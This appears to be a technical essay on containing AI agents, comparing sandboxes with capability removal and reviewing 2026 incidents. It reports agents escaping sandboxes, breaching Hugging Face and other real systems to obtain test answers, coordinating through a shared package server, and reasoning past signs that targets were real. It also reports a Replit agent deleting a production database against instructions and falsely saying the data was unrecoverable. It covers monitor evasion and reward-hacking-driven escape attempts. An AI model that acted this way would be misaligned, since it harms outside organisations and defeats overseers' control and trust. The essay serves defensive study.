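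OpenAI also added an emergency stop, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) describes in its summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. A central system called the Control Room can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. It acts in the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in a program. If the Control Room becomes unavailable, frontier models in research stop producing output. Claude Code does the opposite by default and runs commands without its sandbox when the sandbox is unavailable.

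OpenAI restores live access when its staff begin to use a new model in their work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk and relies more at that stage on the model's training, on classifiers that block dangerous requests, and on monitoring. The company sets stricter limits during research because those models haven't finished their safety training and take huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews one by one. That is a sensible reason to remove live access first where trust is lowest, but removal then postpones the problem of a capable model with real access. According to Constantin, Anthropic similarly cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October.

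### Do more layers mean more safety?

One objection to using both approaches is that every layer takes effort to build and run. OpenAI says its higher standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many workloads were still on hold in August while staff moved them to the new environments. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

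Adding one layer can also weaken another. OpenAI monitors its models partly because isolation may fail, but collecting logs and measurements requires outside connections, and each connection is a possible way out. Anyone adding a layer has to weigh the new code and connections against the added protection.

Supporters of layers reply that an attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of three layers fails against 1% of attacks and that the failures are independent. The chance that all three fail against the same attack is

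0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose the layers share a component, and one attack in a thousand exploits a flaw in it that defeats all three. The combined failure rate rises to about one in a thousand, and a fourth layer that used the same component would hardly lower it. The benefit of layers depends much more on what they share than on how many there are.

Two limits can most simply fail together when they rely on the same software. A system-call filter and a container are separate limits, but one flaw in the kernel they share can defeat both. A virtual machine around the container adds more protection than a second filter would, though it may still share a processor with other machines. In OpenAI's tests, agents used shared hardware to pass signals between machines that had no network link.

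Layers can share a mistaken assumption even if they share no code. If the designers of a sandbox and of a firewall both assume that looking up web addresses is harmless, a model that misuses lookups gets past both. A lookup service of this kind was the weak point in September, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI responded by adding blocks in two independent layers.

Some layers depend on the model itself. OpenAI counts the model's alignment, its tendency to behave as its developers intend, as one layer and monitoring as another. It also says that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. A model that had learned to hide its intentions would weaken both layers at once. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and a defender trained much like the attacker may have the same blind spots.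 Firewalls and leaving out network devices don't depend on the model's honesty, which is a strong reason to keep both measures however well behaved a model seems.

People are a shared component too. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who describes himself as a referee of other people's arguments, takes up the wider dispute in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He begins with the summer's events at OpenAI and criticises the staff as much as the software, writing that the security team "didn't exactly cover itself in glory". The agents first escaped through previously unknown flaws in the only service they were allowed to use to reach the network. But an internal team had noticed an agent's suspicious messages in late May and did nothing, and when OpenAI rebuilt the affected server in July, it left a kernel flaw unpatched that had been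 public for weeks.

Both sides of the dispute can use this history. People who trust sandboxes can say that patching promptly and heeding warnings would have stopped much of the damage. Skeptics can answer that nobody can patch a flaw they don't know about, and that agents found such flaws in the only exit they had. The skeptics have the better argument about relying on any single sandbox. The neglected warning is also evidence that adding layers is not enough by itself, because a monitor helps only if somebody acts on its alerts.

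Quick action matters because the multiplication above assumes that an attack gets only one try. A persistent agent can try again, and it may keep what it has gained. Suppose each attempt on a layer has a 1% chance of success. An agent that holds its position after each success needs about 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in all. If operators use monitoring to catch every partial success and shut the run down each time, the agent has to get through all three layers in a row, which would take about a million runs on average. In September, OpenAI's monitors flagged the model's behavior within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

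OpenAI has tested one of its outer layers, the network limits, separately. According to 虎嗅网, the company built a copy of its setup and gave agents full control of the host machine, as if they had already broken the sandbox and evaded the monitors. This shows how well the network limits hold up alone, which is useful because designers can easily excuse a weak layer by pointing to the others. It can't show that the layers fail independently, because one flaw might still defeat several of them.

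Removal and containment are more likely to fail independently than two sandboxes of the same kind. A mistake in Scala's type checker has no obvious connection to a mistake in a virtual machine monitor, and different people wrote the two programs for different purposes. An attacker who gets past the type checker still has to escape from the virtual machine. However, using both doesn't help against an attack that relies only on actions both layers permit. If the agent's task requires it to send email, the types and the firewall both allow the message, so a planted instruction can change what the message says without defeating either one.

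## How sandboxes have failed

Sandboxes were failing long before anyone ran an AI agent in one. In 2015, Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike disclosed VENOM, a flaw in the code that imitates a floppy disk drive for some virtual machines. Few people still needed a floppy drive, but the code had been in QEMU, a widely used virtual machine monitor, since 2004, and a program inside a virtual machine could exploit the flaw to attack the host. In January 2018, researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that let a program read memory it was not allowed to access. These flaws threatened any sandbox that shared a processor with other software. In 2019, the developers of runc, which starts containers for Docker and many other systems, fixed a flaw that let a malicious container take over its host.

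Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, writes that sandboxes have caused problems for security engineers for more than 30 years. Designers of modern browsers therefore assume that someone will eventually break the sandbox, and they build further defenses and monitoring around it. According to iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, containers, one type of sandbox, "don't contain" because the kernel they share has flaws.

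People found those older flaws, but in 2026 AI agents found new ones without being asked to leave their sandboxes. The public record has more cases, though, of agents doing damage through connections that somebody had permitted, overlooked or deliberately provided.

### The package server that became a way out

The best-documented escape took place at OpenAI between May and July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of its kind by its models the company has identified.

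OpenAI trained and tested its agents in separate containers, each with a shell and Python. The agents got their packages from an internal server, like the shell agent in the test-fixing example. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory and could reach the internet to fetch packages.

The server first failed without being attacked. According to OpenAI's technical report, many containers shared a login that let agents write files to the server. On May 12, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note there asking other agents for it. Agents in other runs found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. They were using the server as a message board, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them.

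The second failure did involve a software flaw. By May 26, agents could make the server send requests to internet addresses of their choice, which made the server a confused deputy.

#### The warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached another company.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the message board and reached the internet | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who later handled the incident did not learn what it meant |
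| June 26 | Gained administrator control of the package server through a previously unknown flaw | No response that day |
| June 27 | Scanned the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the server until it stopped working | Security staff took it offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login and blocked the flaw they knew about |
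| July 8 | Reached the internet again and rebuilt the message board | OpenAI had resumed its cybersecurity tests the day before |
| July 19 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert about unusual use of credentials led staff to stop the tests |

The response on June 27 is harder to excuse than the one in May. The responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test and recognized that the test's agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. Yet when the server failed a week later, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board, so they dealt only with the compromised server.

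Rebuilding the server also did not change the model. The agents that escaped in July ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet existed. After the rebuild, the agents found another previously unknown flaw in the server and a new way to leave notes on it.

On July 9, two agents working separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. When the second tried to reach the internet from there, OpenAI's outbound network controls, a further layer of defense, blocked it. The agent then bypassed those controls by going through the package server.

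#### What the agents reached

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, but they looked for the answers online instead. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. Most of the agents already had the right answer by then. They continued because the published version of the test also checks how a model obtained the answer, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

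The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions. Between July 10 and July 13, they exploited previously unknown flaws in the company's servers and used login credentials that its customers had left publicly exposed. They ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to a single worker to administrator-level access in several clusters.

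They also used a storage account belonging to a customer of a company that OpenAI doesn't name. They broke into another customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, but did not breach Modal's own isolation.

The attack on OpenAI's cluster was separate. On July 19, agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to escape a container and take control of its host machine. From there they gained administrator control of the cluster and access to tokens for the service that stores OpenAI's cloud secrets. They also opened network entry points that may have exposed part of the company's internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data or its products.

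Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI realized its models were responsible when credentials it had recovered from its agents matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

Some agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical in their reasoning and left without taking part. Their refusal gave little protection, because a single willing agent could post a working credential for all the others. The message board also let agents build on progress from earlier runs, so ending one run didn't force the next to start over.

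#### The safeguards that were off

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the tests without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work. The tests also ran without the second model that reviews risky actions and the standing instructions OpenAI gives its released models. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but didn't run them on these tests.

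OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and harness from its released products can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

Both estimates are probably optimistic about the next incident. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this one, so they may do worse with something unfamiliar. A hundredfold reduction is large, but OpenAI runs its models a huge number of times, and the message board shows how much one run's success can help the rest.

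#### Bad luck or bad design?

OpenAI emphasizes the unknown flaws and calls the incident a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Horatau thinks the design was at fault. The agents were isolated from one another, but all could reach one shared component with network access.

Keirstead, an outside expert quoted in The Stack, proposes that the agent instead ask a person or another agent outside the sandbox for a package, which they would put in a folder the agent could only read. This would replace an open-ended service with something close to the four-function agent's narrow package function. Neither the message board nor the requests to the internet would have been possible through a read-only folder, whatever flaws the package server had.

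OpenAI's tools raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19, so Keirstead's further criticism, that the sandbox appeared to have no monitoring, is too strong. The June failure was a decision to let the run continue.

OpenAI's repairs support the view that the design was wrong. It blocked its research sandboxes from using Artifactory on July 20 and later removed the server from them. It required each workload in that environment to run in its own small virtual machine, and added separate network limits at the sandbox and in the cluster. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

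### A second escape, through address lookups

OpenAI had another sandbox escape on September 20. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes an agent that was practicing web searches during training. OpenAI had routed its traffic to a stored copy of the web, but there was a gap in the filter on address lookups, which turn a site's name into a numerical address. The agent reached the live internet through that gap and contacted a public chatbot.

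In its written safety argument for the training run, OpenAI assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. But the automatic shutdown system failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), so the run continued long after the alert.

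The known consequences were minor, but OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models while it checked the fix and looked for other gaps. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that in October the company ended live internet access during frontier training.

The package server and the lookup service shared a weakness, in that each served a legitimate purpose but could do more than its operators had anticipated. Security researchers have found similar weaknesses elsewhere. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a flaw in the network filter of a commercial agent sandbox, with no evidence so far that anyone has exploited it. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a related danger,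 in which a trusted program outside the sandbox acts on files that the agent wrote inside it.

### An internet connection nobody knew about

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to examine its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude broke into a real organization's systems. They involved six runs and three models.

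All three took place in tests that involved Irregular, an outside company that builds and runs such evaluations. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the live internet, and neither company knew.

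| Model | Runs | What it reached | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company with the same name as the fictional one, including a database with several hundred rows of production data | Recognized that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Fifteen outside systems that ran a malicious package it had published, and then more of one security company's infrastructure | Suspected that the internet was real, then talked itself out of the idea |
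| Internal research model | 1 | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided the setting was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The public registry's own security systems removed the package after about an hour.

Anthropic distinguishes these incidents from OpenAI's because Claude didn't break through anything. The connection was open, and Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, against systems it had reason to think were part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description as far as the boundary is concerned, because there was no boundary where Anthropic believed there was one.

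Opus 4.7's behavior fits this account less well, since in all four of its runs it eventually recognized that it was attacking a real company. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic now also blames two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

An OpenAI model also reached a real website from another Irregular test environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. The model exploited a basic weakness in the site and used credentials it found to operate it. OpenAI says this involved neither a sophisticated escape nor a previously unknown flaw. The two competing developers had both relied on Irregular to keep their tests offline, so a weakness in its checks affected both.

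Testing the connection before each run would have caught the error, and Anthropic now requires its partners to do so. The partners must also keep cybersecurity tests offline by default, tell the model exactly what it may access, and monitor what it does. In its own systems, Anthropic has added a classifier that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Telling the model what it may access is the weakest of these measures because it works only if the model complies. However, it would address the false belief behind much of Claude's behavior.

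### Harm without an escape

A sandbox can work exactly as its designers intended and still permit serious harm, if they have given the agent enough power inside it.

In tests reported on August 4, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and disabled the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The model took unauthorized actions on the live internet, according to eSecurity Planet. The institute found no real-world harm and said the model did not escape its sandbox.

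The institute's network boundary couldn't have prevented those actions, because it was meant to let traffic out and an unauthorized request to a website can look much like an authorized one. Stopping such actions would require narrower permissions, such as access to particular sites for particular purposes, or a monitor that can identify what a request is for.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit did more visible damage. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build an application and had told it repeatedly to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him that he could not restore the data, although he later did.

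The agent had valid access to the database, so a virtual machine around its shell would have made no difference. Lemkin's instructions were the only safeguard. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and production databases. That separation would remove one capability by construction, the agent's ability to change the production database while working in development.

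### How many failures needed a new flaw?

Counting Anthropic's three incidents separately, these cases add up to eight.

| Incident | Main cause | Previously unknown software flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server, May to July 2026 | A permitted service that could do too much | Yes, several |
| OpenAI's training run, September 2026 | A gap in the filter on address lookups | None reported |
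| Anthropic's three incidents | An internet connection left on by mistake | No |
| OpenAI's model in Irregular's test | An internet connection left on by mistake | No |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Internet access granted on purpose | No |
| Replit's database deletion | Valid access to the production database | No |

Only one of the eight cases required a previously unknown flaw to get past the sandbox. In five, somebody had left a network limit incomplete or missing. In the other two, the agent already had the access it needed, so the boundary played no part.

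People who favor sandboxes can reasonably conclude that careful configuration would prevent most incidents. But the exception was by far the worst of the eight, and better configuration alone might not have prevented it. Removing the shared login would have made the message board harder to build, but after OpenAI removed it, the agents found another flaw in the server and got out again. A read-only package folder would have protected OpenAI even if nobody knew about those flaws, because the agents would not have had access to the vulnerable software. The strongest lesson from the incident is to limit how much software an agent can reach, which both removal and a well-designed sandbox can do. OpenAI later found flaws in nearly all the remaining outside connections of its training environment, which supports the same conclusion.

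### How much do stronger models raise the risk?

Stronger models are better at finding ways out of sandboxes. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) describes telling a model to escape a virtual machine, which it did three times. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents can also combine weaknesses that look unimportant when security staff assess them one at a time. A small configuration error that a human attacker might never have noticed is therefore more dangerous now.

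Persistence also contributes to sandbox failures. During the ExploitGym tests, agents were more likely to use the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. IT Brief New Zealand reports a similar problem with the long-running OpenAI model that kept probing its sandbox. Its persistence was useful for the extended mathematical work OpenAI had given it, but also gave it more opportunities to take unauthorized actions.

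Training can make models more likely to look for ways out of a sandbox. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind its research model had rewarded agents for completing tasks by tampering with their environment, and that probing became more common as the run went on. Anthropic tested this effect by training a model on 80 environments with known ways to cheat. In simulations, that model was more likely than Anthropic's released models to try to escape sandboxes and attack infrastructure, though it looked largely normal in broad safety tests. Anthropic doesn't claim that such training caused its three incidents.

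A more capable model is not always more inclined to do harm. Of the three Claude models, only the newest stopped when it recognized a real target. Anthropic rightly treats this as weak evidence, since it comes from six runs of three different tests, and the newest model had already broken into a company before it stopped. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is better evidence that the same model can behave very differently under different instructions.

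Greater ability makes the most difference when designers are counting on nobody finding a flaw in the boundary, and less when the way out is already open. Opus 4.7 needed only weak passwords and similar openings to reach a real company's database, and Replit's agent didn't need to attack anything. The public evidence doesn't support an estimate of how much a given increase in ability raises the chance of an escape.

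### Why the incidents give no failure rate

Anthropic reported break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. We can't treat this as the failure rate of a sandbox, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had an open internet connection. If only a few hundred did, six break-ins would be a high rate for a model with an open connection, and we could learn very little from the other runs about what Claude would have done with one.

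The runs aren't independent either. Four of the six used the same test and the same unlucky company name. At OpenAI, agents shared credentials and techniques across runs, so one discovery led to many intrusions. An analyst could count the summer's events as one incident, two escapes with a rebuild in between, or hundreds of violations.

Most of the runs were also unusual because OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute had turned off safeguards that protect ordinary users, and several tests told the model to attack something. A rate from these tests would probably be too high for an office assistant with its normal safeguards, and might be too low for a future model with more skill and time.

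The largest gap is in detection. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, and the company found it in July only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Neither of the two affected organizations it had reached by the end of July had noticed the break-in. Anthropic later reviewed its internal tests and found that models had exploited several sandbox misconfigurations there too, but hadn't compromised any outside system. Developers who haven't searched their old logs can't know whether they have had similar incidents, and no public count includes the sandboxes that contained their models.

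## How removal has failed

An agent can't misuse a capability it doesn't have. But designers can be wrong about which capabilities they have removed, and an agent can still do damage with the ones they leave.

Some designers start with an ordinary programming language, in which any code can open files and start programs, and block the dangerous parts. They have to find every route to a dangerous operation, and missing one can make the other blocks useless. Others start with a language in which code can't affect the outside world, then add a few capabilities. If they forget one, the agent is only less useful. Languages with blocked parts have a much longer record of failures.

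### Blocking parts of Python, Java and JavaScript

Python once came with two modules, rexec and Bastion, for running untrusted code. Under the plan in Python's *Restricted Execution*, a trusted supervisor program builds a "padded cell" for the untrusted code and defines the only functions that code can use to reach sensitive resources. In January 2003 Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, announced that he was disabling both modules. In *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py*, van Rossum (2003) wrote that he lacked the resources to fix their security problems, and that the holes Python 2.2 had opened were "big enough to drive an airplane carrier through".

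Python's rexec module, which was meant to run untrusted code in a restricted environment, depended on details of the language that other Python developers felt free to change. Python 2.2 merged built-in types with programmer-defined classes, which changed how objects worked throughout the language. Nobody had updated rexec to match or ever audited it exhaustively, according to a withdrawn Python guide that Germano (2003), in *Security and the rexec module*, passed on to developers of the graphics program Blender. The change also affected PL/Python, which runs Python functions inside PostgreSQL databases. In Lane and van Rossum's exchange, *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+*, van Rossum explained that the fault was deep in the new class code and that repairing it would require rethinking the security implications of everything there.

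Java's developers put far more work into restricting their language. Java's Security Manager dates from the first release, when browsers ran small downloaded programs called applets and had to keep them away from the user's files. In *JEP 411*, a proposal to retire the feature, Mullan (2021) recalls that Java 1.0 had only eight core packages, so its developers could put a permission check in front of each dangerous operation. Java 1.2 treated all code as untrusted until someone granted it specific permissions.

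The library then grew much larger. By the time of Mullan and Buckley's *JEP 486*, more than 1,000 methods had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges to do routine work. For example, a program that asks for the local time may not have permission to read files, but Java's clock code has to read a time-zone file to answer, so it uses its own, stronger permission on the program's behalf. Each of those 1,200 methods was a potential confused deputy, and Java's developers had to review every change to them.

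Few applications benefited from this work. The Security Manager was slow and stayed off by default. A developer who wanted only to limit which files a program could read also had to list every other permission the program needed. Many gave up and granted every permission. Mullan writes that the Security Manager offered no protection against 19 of the 25 weaknesses on a 2020 industry list of the most dangerous kinds of software weakness. Java's developers deprecated it in Java 17 and permanently disabled it in Java 24, as Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* confirms. Mullan and Buckley recommend containers, hypervisors and operating-system limits instead.

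Java's case is mainly evidence about how much work it takes to maintain checks. The two proposals show that a large team with control over the whole language found keeping the checks correct too much work for the few people who used them. The proposals don't list escapes or show that a well-maintained system of checks must leak.

JavaScript has the longest list of actual escapes. The vm2 library runs untrusted code in the same process as the host application and places intermediary objects between the two. Its founder, Patrik Simek, closed the project in July 2023 after nine years. He wrote that the growing complexity of Node, the platform vm2 runs on, had left the project with an escape so complicated that fixing it seemed impossible. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* reports that two critical escapes became public soon afterward, with no patches planned.

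The project came back to life in late 2025, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Security Alert*, and Averlon's *CVE-2023-37466* notes that version 3.10.0 fixed one of the two 2023 escapes. New ones followed:

| Date in 2026 | Kind of fault | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| January | The library filtered one of two parallel routes out of the sandbox and left the other open | 9.8 out of 10 |
| May | Sandboxed code could change basic objects that it shared with the host application | 10 out of 10 |
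| September | The part that decides which outside modules code may load could allow the wrong ones | Critical |

The first two entries come from OSV's *CVE-2026-22709* (2026) and *CVE-2026-44005* (2026), and the third from OffSeq's *vm2 before 3.12.2 contains an authorization bypass in the NodeVM external-module resolver* (2026). The vm2 maintainers fixed all three, but they write on the project page that JavaScript has so many ways to get from one object to another that an airtight sandbox within one process is extremely difficult to build. They expect more bypasses and recommend stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources.

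Restricted interpreters made for AI agents have had the same trouble. Hugging Face's smolagents library lets agents act by writing Python, and its local interpreter permits only approved modules and operations. In 2025 Hugging Face fixed a flaw that let code use approved parts of Python to reach forbidden ones. Borkent, who wrote a small Clojure interpreter called SCI, gives a similar warning in *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe*. When SCI ran on JavaScript, some functions it allowed by default gave code access to all of JavaScript.

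In Python, vm2 and these interpreters, the designers overlooked a route back to the full language. The number of such routes grows as the language does, and its other developers add new ones without thinking about the sandbox. An agent that writes thousands of programs and sees an error message after each failure has a good chance of finding one, by accident or by persistence.

### Languages that start with nothing

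Object-capability languages have also had faults. Unsafe library methods turned up during work on E and Joe-E. A 2023 security advisory for the library that implements Hardened JavaScript describes how confined code could reach the host's module loader because a filter failed to recognize one way of writing the request. Google archived Caja in 2021, citing known vulnerabilities and a lack of maintenance.

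The faults in E, Joe-E and Hardened JavaScript were in the trusted code, such as a list of permitted methods or a filter on source code, that was supposed to make a real language obey Miller's four rules for obtaining a reference. The rules themselves were not at fault. Joe-E, Caja and Hardened JavaScript all restrict an existing language, so they share some of rexec's problem. They differ from rexec mostly in how they treat a library method that nobody has reviewed. Joe-E forbids it, so Joe-E programs can't use a new Java feature until somebody has checked it.

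This shorter record is weak evidence that the approach is safer in practice, because far fewer people used Joe-E than vm2 and few attackers had a reason to study it. WebAssembly is a better test because its modules also start with almost no capabilities and it has many users. In October 2026 the developers of Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime, fixed two critical flaws in its compiler. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that either flaw could have let a hostile module escape, though one worked only on ARM64 processors. Giving a module a short list of imports offers little protection from such a flaw, because the compiler enforces the list.

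### What TACIT has to trust

TACIT depends on its Scala compiler in the same way. It also depends on a runtime, a library that guards files and the network, and an optional local model for secrets. Odersky and colleagues put the reusable library at about 1,000 lines of Scala. A developer then writes a few hundred more lines for each field of work, such as the airline's customer service, and one person could read the library and those additions in a day or two.

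Most of the trusted code is in the compiler and the Java runtime. The machine-checked proofs about capture checking cover only a mathematical model of the type system, so a compiler bug could let through code that the model forbids. Capture checking is also experimental, so the compiler's developers are probably still changing it.

The library contains ordinary checks as well as types. When an agent opens a file, TACIT checks at run time whether the path is inside the folder the agent requested. The four-function agent needs the same check, and a mistake in it would have the same result. Library authors can also mark a component as safe, so that the compiler skips its usual restrictions. A cache of earlier results needs this treatment because it changes stored data, even though callers can't tell. The author has to verify by hand that the component is harmless. If the author is wrong, the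 compiler will treat a dangerous function as harmless in every program that uses it.

Removal can also fail because of human error. TACIT wraps a file's contents only if someone has marked its folder as classified. If a folder of contracts is missing from the list, the agent receives the contracts as plain text, and the type system does not protect them. In LACUNA, Zhao and colleagues also trust the program that contains the gaps, so the model can use any powerful variable that a programmer leaves accessible from a gap.

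Odersky and colleagues exclude three kinds of harm from their guarantees.

**Wrong answers**

An agent can summarize a contract badly or cancel the wrong reservation with code that passes every check, because the types limit only which operations the agent can perform.

**Timing channels.** An agent's code could leak one bit of a secret by running for a long or short time depending on the secret's value. This is an example of Lampson's covert channel. Leaking one bit of a contract does little harm, but repeated leaks could reveal a short access key.

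**External commands.** Once an agent's code starts another program, the compiler's guarantee no longer applies. Only the list of permitted commands limits what happens next.

### How one command can restore the rest

The exclusion of external commands matters most for coding agents, because a permitted program can restore the ambient authority that the language removed. How much of it the agent can use depends on what the program does with its input. A program that counts the words in a file only reads the file as data, but a shell or a Python interpreter executes it, so an agent that can write a file and start the interpreter can do anything the interpreter can. Many development tools also execute instructions from their input, even though their names suggest a single narrow purpose.

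| Permitted command | What it seems to allow | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Test runner | Checking the project | Run any code in the test files |
| Build tool | Compiling the project | Run any code in the build settings |
| Package installer | Adding a library | Run setup code from the package |
| Word counter | Counting words | Little else |

Odersky and colleagues advise operators to permit only specific safe commands, and give `git diff` and `sbt` as examples. They also advise combining TACIT with a sandbox where security is critical. `sbt`, Scala's usual build tool, is a poor example because the build settings it reads are themselves Scala programs, which an agent may be able to edit.

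The same thing happens inside programming languages. Users of vm2 can permit all of Node's built-in modules with a single asterisk. These include the module that starts other programs, and the maintainers tell users to treat this setting as having no sandbox at all. Another setting lets sandboxed code create a second sandbox inside the first and choose its permissions, and the outer sandbox's limits don't apply to it. Both settings are convenient and look like minor options in a configuration file.

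A designer can avoid the problem by giving the agent a function for each purpose instead of a command. A function that runs one named test in a virtual machine, using a copy of the test files that the agent can't edit, restores very little of the removed capability. But it is less useful to an agent whose job is to write tests.

### Harmless tools that are dangerous together

Even without a general-purpose command, an agent can combine small powers into a large one. Suppose an office assistant can read its user's email and create calendar events with guests. Reading email changes nothing, and calendar invitations seem harmless. But the assistant can paste a private message into an event's description and invite a stranger, which shares the message even though nobody gave the assistant a function for sending private mail to strangers.

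Removing some capabilities can fail when the remaining ones are dangerous in combination. Java's developers encountered this problem long before AI agents. Mullan reports that some permissions let a program combine safe operations to get an effect that would have required a more powerful permission if requested directly. Simon Willison calls one especially risky combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow an instruction in the text and send the data to whoever wrote it.

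Reviewers easily miss such combinations because they usually examine tools one at a time. Twenty tools need 20 reviews, but they form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Each new tool also creates combinations with every tool already approved.

Limits on the flow of information handle this better than limits on individual tools. In the calendar example, CaMeL could tag the message as private and refuse to put it in an invitation to a stranger. TACIT could deliver the message in a wrapper that the calendar function doesn't accept. Either way, a designer has to decide which information is sensitive and where it may go, but doesn't have to foresee each sequence of tool calls. These limits don't cover combinations of calls that do harm without leaking anything. An agent that is allowed to cancel reservations and issue refunds could empty an account through a long series of permitted steps, so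 it would also need a limit on the total refunded.

### Permissions that outlast the task

An agent may also keep a power after it no longer needs it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies coding agents that need a file for one part of a job but can still change it for the rest of the session. Designers of capability systems have long known how to withdraw access. The paper's system, PORTICO, adds a way to decide when to do so, and also changes what the model sees.

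Before a task starts, somebody writes a contract that lists what the agent may use at first, what it may request later, which events end each extra permission, and what is always forbidden. PORTICO sits between the model and its tools and enforces the contract. In the paper's running example, an agent must add a timeout setting to one file and then carry the change into a second file, which prepares data for storage.

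| Step | The agent | PORTICO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts the task | Supplies access to the first file, its test and the test command |
| 2 | Tries to read some packaging notes | Refuses, since the contract doesn't allow them |
| 3 | Requests the second file | Issues temporary handles for reading and writing it |
| 4 | Edits the file, and the tests pass | Cancels the handles |
| 5 | Tries an old handle again | Refuses before anything happens |

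A handle is an opaque token that PORTICO looks up in its records, so the model can't invent one. After step 4, the handles disappear from the list of tools the model receives. The model may still remember the file's name, but the name alone doesn't permit anything. The model also can't extend its access by claiming that the work isn't finished, because only events from a trusted source count, such as a test run that PORTICO started or an approval from a person.

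To isolate the effect of withdrawal, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same times but never withdrew them. The live trials used Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model well behind the best of late 2026.

| Test | PORTICO | Grants never canceled |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agent could reread the file after its permission should have ended | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
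| Forbidden write through an old handle, scripted | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Forbidden effect through an old handle, with a live model | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

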